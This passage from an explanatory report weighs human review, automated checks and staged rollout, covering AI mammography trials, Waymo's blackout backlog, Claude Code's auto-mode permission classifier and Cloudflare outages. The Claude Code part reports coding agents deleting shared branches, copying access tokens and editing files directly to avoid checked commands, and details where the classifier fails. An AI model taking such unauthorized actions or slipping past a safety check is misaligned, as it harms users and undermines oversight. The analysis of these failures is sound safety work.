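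The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but it also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those cancers plus interval cancers. It rose mostly because screening found more cancers, some of which might never have harmed the patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

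For the claims agency, the most important limit is that a radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial supports giving some cases less human attention, but not giving them none. The trial also can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks on the images. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist in Barcelona, adds in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its readers had moderate to high experience.

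The Norwegian study shows how such a score can miss the cases that matter most. It ran two versions of an AI model on past screening examinations. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the older version gave the top score to 87.1% and the newer one to 93.5%. But among examinations of women who later had an interval cancer, both versions gave the top score to only about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, one radiologist would have read the other 55%. Many of those cancers may not have been visible yet, so even a perfect model might not give all of these examinations the top score. But a developer who tested the new version only on cancers found at screening would see an improvement that did not extend to interval cancers.

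### Leaving the confident cases unread: the PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from Germany about the cases nobody would read. The study, called PRAIM, analyzed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The software, from the company Vara, labels an examination only when its confidence is high. It labeled 57% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest unlabeled. At least one author is affiliated with Vara.

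Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they started. When the software classed an examination as suspicious, the radiologist first read it without help, and an alert appeared only if they judged it unsuspicious. They could then change their mind or reject the alert. This order lets the radiologist form an opinion before the software can influence it, at least in the cases where missing a cancer is most likely.

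Radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. That is 17.6% more (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and they did not recall more women for further tests. The alerts that radiologists accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than three recalls per cancer. Among the 154,891 examinations in the AI group with a "normal" tag, radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer. Human reading therefore found some cancers in examinations the software had tagged as normal, but many healthy women had an anxious wait for each cancer found.

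Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 57%. Radiologists would have recalled 15% fewer women than in the group without AI and still found 16.7% more cancers. This policy is closer than MASAI to the claims agency's plan to leave most decisions unread, but the results are only calculated, since no patient was screened this way.

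Radiologists might also have found more than those 20 cancers if they had read more carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 30 seconds on one without an opinion. In the group without AI support, the software classed 107,164 examinations as normal without showing radiologists the result, and they found 25 cancers among them. That is one in about 4,300, compared with one in 7,700 when radiologists used the software. The numbers are small, and a difference in the patients could explain the gap, but it is consistent with the tag making radiologists read less carefully.

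PRAIM was not randomized. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and some used it to read the examinations it tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and their checks gave similar results. They had not yet followed the women long enough to count interval cancers, so MASAI remains the better evidence on the cancers that screening misses.

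*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). But radiologists read the same examinations, so no woman's result depended on the AI alone.

### When referrals exceed the staff

All of these programs had enough radiologists to review the cases that reached them. A referral rule that sorts every case correctly can still fail if too many cases arrive at once.

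Suppose one reviewer takes a minute per request on average and requests arrive at random. Let the load be the requests that arrive per minute as a share of those the reviewer can handle. Then

average wait = time per request × load ÷ (1 − load)

At half load, a request waits one minute on average before the reviewer starts on it. At 90% it waits nine minutes, and at 99% more than an hour and a half. A large team can handle random bursts of requests much better, because somebody is usually free. The table compares one reviewer with a hypothetical team of 70 who share a single queue, again with each review taking a minute.

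| Load | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, team of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 minute | under 1 second |
| 80% | 4 minutes | under 1 second |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.5 seconds |
| 95% | 19 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 99% | 99 minutes | 77 seconds |
| 120% | 12 minutes after an hour, and rising | 12 minutes after an hour, and rising |

Above 100% of capacity, the average wait keeps growing. At 120%, the team of 70 receives 84 requests a minute and handles 70, so the backlog grows by 14 a minute. After an hour, 840 requests are waiting and a new one will wait 12 minutes. A lone reviewer at 99% has a longer average wait, but only because that average covers a very long period. Managers of a large team get little warning, because waits are negligible at 90% of capacity, but a rise in demand of a third creates a backlog that lasts until demand falls or help arrives.

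The formulas assume that requests arrive independently, but doubtful cases often arrive together. If the system has trouble with a new claim form, thousands of claims become doubtful on the same morning. The agency's 21 reviewers can read about 10,000 claims a day, so if referrals rise from 1% to 3% of decisions, the backlog grows by 20,000 claims a day. The agency must then decide whether to hold the unread claims, let the system's decisions on them take effect, or apply some other default. Waiting costs a claimant perhaps $10 a day, but it can be much more dangerous for a car in the middle of an intersection.

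### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in the city, can ask a remote assistant for help when a situation is unclear, which is a form of selective review.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days later, gives the company's account. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that this is right. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage produced "a concentrated spike" in requests, which led to a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new and much smaller.

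Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to go on without outside help. In more than 96% of those cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In January a company representative described such obstructions to the state regulator as a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

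At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* adds that these 70 are the staff on duty at any one time for the whole fleet, which Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) put at more than 2,500 cars. The Voice of San Francisco reported that just over 800 Waymo cars had entered the blackout area. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

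Going by these numbers, average demand was probably manageable. Even if all 7,000 crossings fell within six hours, there were about 19 a minute. If every crossing had produced a request, 70 assistants could have kept up as long as each request took less than about three and a half minutes, though they also had other cities to serve. This fits Waymo's statement that the requests were concentrated. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, told the hearing that the cars coped in the early stages and that the trouble grew toward evening. But outsiders can't check the explanation, because Waymo has not published how many requests arrived or how long each took, and it declined to tell the city's supervisors how many cars it has per assistant.

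Other explanations are possible. CBS News reported that cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed. Bryant Walker Smith, a scholar of driverless cars, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that driverless-car companies sort and assign requests badly when there are too many, which can make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Smith called this speculation, but it is plausible because some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival could therefore give a car permission to go when it had no room to move.

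Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Smith's criticism is more about the design. A car that waits for help in a live traffic lane has not reached a safe state, the condition a system falls back to when it can't continue normally. If the car could pull over while it waited, a slow answer would inconvenience only its passenger.

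Critics disagree about whether the cars need more human help or less. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and that less human involvement would be safer. Extra staff would have shortened the queue, but a company that kept enough of them for such a rare evening would pay most of them to wait the rest of the time. Fewer requests would also have shortened it, but the cars would have made more unchecked decisions at dark intersections.

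Waymo mostly chose to reduce the number of requests its cars make for remote assistance. It now tells the whole fleet when there is a regional outage, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights, Jain said in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). According to SFCTA, the company has also given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by priority, but it would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

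Chow's rule supports the change in principle. When staff are idle, a request takes a minute of someone's time. When 800 requests are waiting, it also delays every car behind it in the queue, so cars should ask only about more serious doubts. One message to the fleet also replaces hundreds of answers to the same question. But a wrong message would affect hundreds of cars, not just the one that asked.

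It is not clear whether the changes are enough. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and that Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies. A holiday crowd is a different problem from a blackout, so a message about dark traffic lights would not have helped.

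## Automated checks in place of human approval

Waymo cut the number of questions its cars ask people. Anthropic, an AI company, has done something similar with Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Claude Code used to ask users before running a command or changing a file, unless they had told it not to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 a second AI model would answer most of these requests for subscribers to several plans. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in this "auto mode" by default, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

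Replacing human approval with automated checks lowers expected harm if the model stops more harmful actions than users would have, without blocking too many useful ones.

### Why agents ask, and why people stop reading

A coding agent can do harm that doesn't appear in the code it writes, such as deleting data with a command or exposing a password by reading a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. Another copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database. Approval prompts give the user a chance to stop such actions.

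Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the prompts for single actions. This alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user approves 99.9% of requests. The steps users take to avoid prompts are stronger evidence of carelessness. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

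Developers describe the same habits in surveys. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One developer said in an interview that the prompts defeat the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

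Developers who carefully review their agents' code do not seem to be much more careful with approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful, with 70% often approving without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

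Some approval prompts contain too little information for even a careful reader to judge the risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). A request to run a project's setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

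### What to ask a person

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of single actions. The two rates don't measure the same skill, since users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they noticed a danger. But users can compare a plan with what they want without having to decode a command.

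People seem to intervene mainly when an agent has misunderstood what they want. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. A designer should therefore ask people about the aim, scope and consequences of an action, and have software check command syntax.

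Most current prompts do the reverse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that the typical prompt in a commercial product shows a raw command on a single line, and that the most informative formats appear only with file edits and plans. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make clear whether an action can be reversed, and that users be able to refuse one action without ruling out the whole approach. For example, a developer may not be able to answer "Run the migration command?" without being told that the command will remove three tables from the database and that there is no backup.

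An approved plan still needs some later checks, because the agent may depart from it or a step that sounds harmless may do something unexpected. In the survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when its instructions were ambiguous.

Showing people fewer prompts does not by itself make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond what the task required. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including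 spending money and deleting things.

The people who set rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they stopped only 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that saw every prompt. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the assignment was not fully random.

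### How Claude Code's check works

Claude Code's automated check replaces the prompt with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those it allows and those it blocks. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. Some actions go ahead unchecked. Reading and searching files changes nothing, and a user can inspect and undo edits inside the project folder with version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code. The user's own permission rules also still apply, but Claude Code sets aside any that are broad enough to let arbitrary programs run.
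2. A fast filter examines everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
3. If the filter flags an action, the same model looks at it again and this time reasons before it answers. Claude Code blocks the action only if this second judgment also goes against it.
4. The agent receives the reason for the refusal, with an instruction to look for a safer method and not a way around the block.
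5. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user present, it stops.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", for example, the classifier should block the agent from deleting branches on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

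This arrangement avoids the backlog that Waymo's cars ran into, because the automated check blocks a doubtful action immediately and the agent can continue without waiting for a person to answer. It suits coding agents because they can usually try another method or skip the step.

### What the second judgment gains and loses

Anthropic published error rates for the first version in March 2026. It tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

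| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter followed by second judgment | 0.4% | 17% |

The second judgment can only release actions that the filter flagged, so it reduces needless refusals but increases misses. Out of 10,000 ordinary actions, the filter flags 850 and the second judgment releases 810 of them. Out of 100 overreaching actions, the filter flags about 93 and the second judgment releases about 10 of them.

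Whether this is a good exchange depends on how common and how harmful overreaching actions are. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, then over 10,000 actions the second judgment prevents about 810 needless refusals and lets through about one additional overreaching action. That is worthwhile if the action does less harm than 800 or so needless refusals. A needless refusal usually leads only to another attempt, so the exchange looks good if the agent overwrites a temporary file but not if it deletes a production database. Anthropic has since added categories of action that the classifier should never approve, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

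The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, one user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix the problem with better instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good. The classifier's main weakness is therefore in judging what the user meant, which the user knows best.

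### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

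The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers approved 800 commands that the classifier blocked, and the classifier allowed only six that testers stopped. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

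The decline fits the surveys and radiologists' automation bias, but part of it could come from which testers reached 50 prompts. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so that group may have included more people who never read them. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, which would have reduced this problem.

The testers also had less reason to be careful than a developer would, because they were working in a test environment and would have lost nothing if a file were deleted. People protecting their own work would probably do better, but they would have to do more than six times better to match the classifier on these commands. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if it runs longer without interruption. Its announcement doesn't list the commands Anthropic chose or report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

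How many dangerous actions people catch depends heavily on the task. Yan's participants who saw every prompt stopped 60% of the overreaching actions, more than four times the testers' rate, even though none of them worked in software. They read plain-language descriptions and made only 18 decisions. More than a third of the actions were overreaching, so they had more reason to be suspicious than a developer who meets one dangerous command in a long session. The 13.6% is better read as the performance of people clicking through technical prompts than as a limit on human review.

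Yan also tested a model that screened the actions first. It referred ten of the 18 to the participants, including all seven overreaching ones. The participants then stopped those seven 54% of the time, so screening out harmless requests saved effort but did not improve their judgment. Claude Code's classifier instead refuses suspicious actions itself.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session did and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

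This evidence comes from real work with consequences, which the experiment lacked. But users chose their own mode. Cautious developers may keep manual approval for their riskiest systems, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. People who give agents long tasks, with more opportunities to go wrong, may prefer auto mode, which would make auto mode look worse instead. A model did the grading, and its errors might differ between the two kinds of session.

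The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions. Then out of a million sessions of each kind, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm. Manual approval would be safer whenever auto-mode sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic has not published the flagging rates, so the comparison is consistent with its claim but can't establish it.

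### Independent tests of the classifier

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with human testers, but two have tested the classifier, and both found far more misses than Anthropic did.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an April test in which Claude Code received 128 requests that were deliberately vague about which systems it could touch or how much it could change. The agent took 253 actions that altered something. Claude Code's auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

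Part of the reason was that 37% of all the actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't check. When the usual command for a cleanup was unavailable, agents tended to edit the files directly, which had the same effect but went unchecked. A user can often reverse such an edit, so these misses may be less harmful than one would expect from the percentage. But even among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the overreaching ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they tested much more ambiguous requests. The difference does show that the miss rate depends strongly on how clearly users state what they want.

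Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a different weakness in *Shall We Approve?*: the classifier classifies a command by its text. The same cleanup command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on instructions stored in the project. The team built 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked the agent to run also destroyed a protected file. With auto mode on, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% of a broader set of 682 tasks. However, the team ran the agent and the classifier on other companies' models, so these numbers don't describe Anthropic's product.

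The team's own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed workspace with no network connection. A model then reads a short report of what the command did and decides whether to keep or discard the result. When the researchers replaced the built-in classifier with Caper and changed nothing else, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% of the tasks with a hidden danger, and from 14.8% to 10.0% of the broader set. The report also reduced false alarms. In harmless versions of the hidden-danger tasks, Caper's model blocked 61.8% of the tools without the report and 1.0% with it. These results come from the system's inventors, and the method works only for effects that stay inside the workspace, which rules out actions such as sending a payment.

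Anthropic limits its own claim similarly. In its first account, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action by hand, and in its August announcement it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. That advice is reasonable if such changes are rare and the reviewer can see what each one will do. But none of these studies measured how many errors developers catch when they get a few well-explained requests about systems they know, so there is no human figure to compare with the classifier's 89%.

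## Staged rollout

Reviewers and automated checks examine outputs one at a time, and both miss some errors. A staged rollout limits how many cases these errors can affect, because the developer gives a new version more cases only if monitoring finds no faults.

Staged rollout lowers expected harm only if the fault appears among the early cases, the monitoring measures whatever has gone wrong, and each stage lasts long enough for the harm to become visible. If the new version is better than the old one, staging also delays the improvement for most people.

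### Four ways to start small

In shadow mode, a developer runs a new system on real cases and records its outputs without acting on them. The claims agency could run a new version on all of a day's million claims while the old version still decides them. If the two disagree on 2,000 claims, reviewers can check which version was right in about 33 hours of work. arc42, a reference site on software architecture, describes this as testing "at zero user risk". But the comparison doesn't reveal errors that both versions make, or how people would respond to the new outputs, such as whether claimants would appeal. Shadow mode also suits agents poorly, because an agent's second step usually depends on what its first step changed, and in shadow mode the first step isn't carried out.

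A canary release sends a small share of real cases, often 1–5% according to arc42, to the new version while the old one handles the rest. Because the outputs take effect, the developer can count crashes, complaints and appeals and compare them with those from an equally large group on the old version. A canary release doesn't reveal problems that depend on scale. For example, if only 1% of Waymo's cars had requested help at dark traffic lights, its 70 remote assistants would probably have answered immediately. Harm can also spread beyond the cases sent to the new version, because both versions usually write to the same database and a faulty canary can corrupt records that the old version reads.

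Releasing a system to more users in steps exposes such problems gradually. A developer might start with 1% of users, then move to 5%, 25% and finally everyone, pausing at each step. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes a tool from Amazon's cloud computing business that does this for machine-learning models. The tool moves traffic to the new model in two steps or several equal ones, monitors preset alarms for a "baking period", and can switch back automatically. How well this works depends on what the alarms measure. For example, an alarm for slow responses won't go off if a claims model starts quickly refusing valid claims.

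A developer can also choose the first users, such as its own employees, volunteers or a few organizations it trusts. It can then ask them what went wrong, which it can rarely do with a random 1% of the public. But results from experienced volunteers are a poor basis for estimating how often a new version will mislead other users.

### How many cases reveal a fault

If each case has a probability *p* of going wrong, the chance that *n* cases all go right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Therefore

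chance of seeing at least one error in *n* cases = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For small *p*, this reaches 95% at about 3/*p* cases. In the claims system, where the fault makes 1 decision in 10,000 wrong, that is 30,000 cases. A version that handles every claim reaches that number in 43 minutes, and a version that handles 1% of claims takes three days. Either way, the 30,000 cases contain about three errors, so staging does not reduce the number of wrong decisions made while the agency is collecting those cases.

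A staged rollout reduces the harm done between the discovery of errors and the response to them. If staff need two more days to examine the errors, agree that the new version is at fault and withdraw it, only the users in the current stage are exposed during that time.

| Share of claims on the new version | Time to reach 30,000 cases | Errors while counting | Errors during the two-day delay | Total |
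|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43 minutes | 3 | 200 | 203 |
| 10% | 7 hours | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| 1% | 3 days | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 30 days | 3 | 0.2 | about 3 |

Reducing the release from 1% to 0.1% prevents fewer than two errors and takes 27 more days. If an automatic alarm could withdraw the version within a minute of the third error, a full release would also cause only about three errors, and staging would be nearly pointless for this fault. Staging would still help with a fault that makes every decision wrong, because a full release would get about 700 claims wrong in that minute and a 1% release about seven.

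These figures assume that the agency recognizes every error it sees. If its staff recognize only one in ten, they need 300,000 cases to be likely to spot an error, and about 30 errors will have occurred by then.

They also assume that any error signals a fault, but the old version makes errors too. Suppose the old version gets 1 decision in 20,000 wrong and the new one may be wrong twice as often. In 200,000 cases, the agency would expect 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the doubled rate. If it withdraws the new version when it counts 16 or more errors, it will catch a doubling 84% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. With far fewer cases, the comparison mostly reflects chance, a problem arc42 also warns about.

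At 1% of claims, the trial takes 20 days to cover 200,000 cases. If the new version is twice as bad, the small release prevents about 99 extra errors compared with a full release with the same two-day delay. But if it is twice as good, the agency misses about 495 corrections while it waits. At 10% of claims, the trial takes two days, prevents about 90 extra errors if the version is worse, and misses about 45 corrections if it is better. So the smallest first stage isn't always the safest, especially when the new version fixes a known problem.

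### Harms too rare or too slow to appear

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A developer's self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

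The estimate is now mostly of historical interest, since a fleet of 2,500 cars, about the size of Waymo's after the San Francisco blackout, would need six months at the same pace. But the statistical problem returns with each software update. Miles driven with an older version are evidence about the new one only as far as the two behave alike, and a trial of a few days cannot rule out a doubled death rate. A developer can instead track more common events, such as hard braking, if it has reason to believe that they rise and fall with deaths.

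Even common harms can go undetected in a staged rollout if they appear only after the early stages end. Suppose the agency learns of wrongly refused claims only when claimants appeal, which takes them 60 days. It releases the new version to 1% of claims, sees no appeals in three days and extends it to all claims. By the time the first appeals arrive, the version has made about 5,700 wrong decisions. To prevent this, the agency would have to keep the new version at 1% of claims for more than 60 days or find a faster test, such as having experts re-examine a sample of refusals.

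### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

A fault that breaks nearly every case should be easiest for a staged rollout to catch. On November 18, 2025, such a fault reached the whole network of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other websites, because the company staged its software releases but not its configuration files. Cloudflare handles roughly 20% of global web traffic, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026).

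Cloudflare uses a machine-learning classifier to estimate whether each request for a web page comes from a person or a bot. The classifier reads a file that lists the traits, or features, it should use. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine to protect customers against new kinds of attack.

Cloudflare (2025) reported on the day of the outage that engineers had changed the access permissions on a database. As a side effect, the query that builds the feature file began to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it had a limit of 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed instead of rejecting it, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

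| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20–11:28 | Failures begin (the company's account gives both times) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem, and staff start investigating a minute later |
| 13:05 | Staff route two internal services around the failing software, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the classifier's file is the trigger and concentrate on restoring an earlier one |
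| 14:24 | Staff stop the creation and distribution of new files |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

ThousandEyes (2025), an external internet monitoring service, also recorded failures from about 11:30. Within minutes, the failures affected a significant share of the Cloudflare-dependent services it tracks.

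Cloudflare noticed the problem within minutes but took about two hours to find the cause, partly because it was making the database change gradually. Only the updated parts of the database produced bad files, so the network received either a good file or a bad one every five minutes and kept recovering and failing again. The staff suspected an attack, especially because the company's status page, which runs on other companies' systems, happened to fail at the same time. The gradual database change was a kind of staged rollout, but it protected nobody because each bad file went straight to every machine.

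Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers with rules to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. Monitoring that counted only crashes and error pages would have missed this.

On December 5, another configuration change took down 28% of the applications on Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Engineers had been rushing to protect customers from a newly found weakness in React, a popular programming tool. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) found that both outages followed a configuration change that went to the entire network within seconds. The company released new software gradually, first to its own employees and then to growing percentages of customers, and the system could reverse a release automatically. The company concluded that sending configuration changes so quickly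 is often useful but "rarely necessary".

In 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished a redesign. Its new system, Snapstone, releases most configuration changes in stages, monitors the effect and reverses them if something goes wrong. If a machine can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. If it has none, it lets traffic through without the function the file configures. For some services, changes go to customers on free plans first. This puts more of the risk on people who don't pay but may still depend on the service.

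Cloudflare says that the November fault would now affect no more than a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. That is plausible, because the file made the software crash immediately. When nearly every affected request fails, a few minutes at 1% of traffic are enough to reveal the fault. But a file that made the bot scores slightly less accurate might go unnoticed for days, and the rollout can't take that long because the file has to be updated every few minutes.

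### The evidence for the redesign so far

An outage on February 20, 2026, while the redesign was still under way, shows the value of making a change slowly. Some customers own blocks of internet addresses and have Cloudflare announce them to the rest of the internet. Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that a new cleanup program was supposed to remove only the blocks due for deletion, but it started removing all of them because of a badly formed request.

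The program withdrew the blocks one after another, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306, or a quarter. At that pace it would have withdrawn the rest within another two and a half hours. If the withdrawals had all taken effect at once, as the configuration file did in November, every customer with such addresses would have gone offline. Still, the program had no automatic stop, and Cloudflare did not restore the last customers until 23:03, more than five hours after the first withdrawals.

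Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that the cleanup program was itself part of Cloudflare's reliability work, since it replaced a risky manual procedure. A tool that makes changes safer is also a change, and Cloudflare released this one before the staged system for such changes was ready.

In June 2026, after the redesign, Cloudflare had two smaller failures in one weekend, according to Tech Times. A hardware fault in Dallas caused errors for about 20 minutes. Cloudflare had fixed a problem on June 3 with some of the certificates that browsers use to verify websites, but it came back on June 5 and lasted about ten hours. Both failures had limited reach, but neither is a good test of the redesign, because the first didn't involve a new release and Tech Times doesn't say whether a configuration change caused the second.

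The redesign will be hard to judge by counting large outages. Cloudflare called the November outage its worst since 2019. If failures of that size happen about once every six years, the company would have to go 18 years without one before anyone could be 95% confident that they had become rarer. The faults that the staged system stops would provide better evidence sooner. arc42 suggests releasing a deliberately faulty version to see whether the monitoring catches it before the first step ends. Cloudflare has not published such a test or a count of the changes that Snapstone has reversed.

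### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

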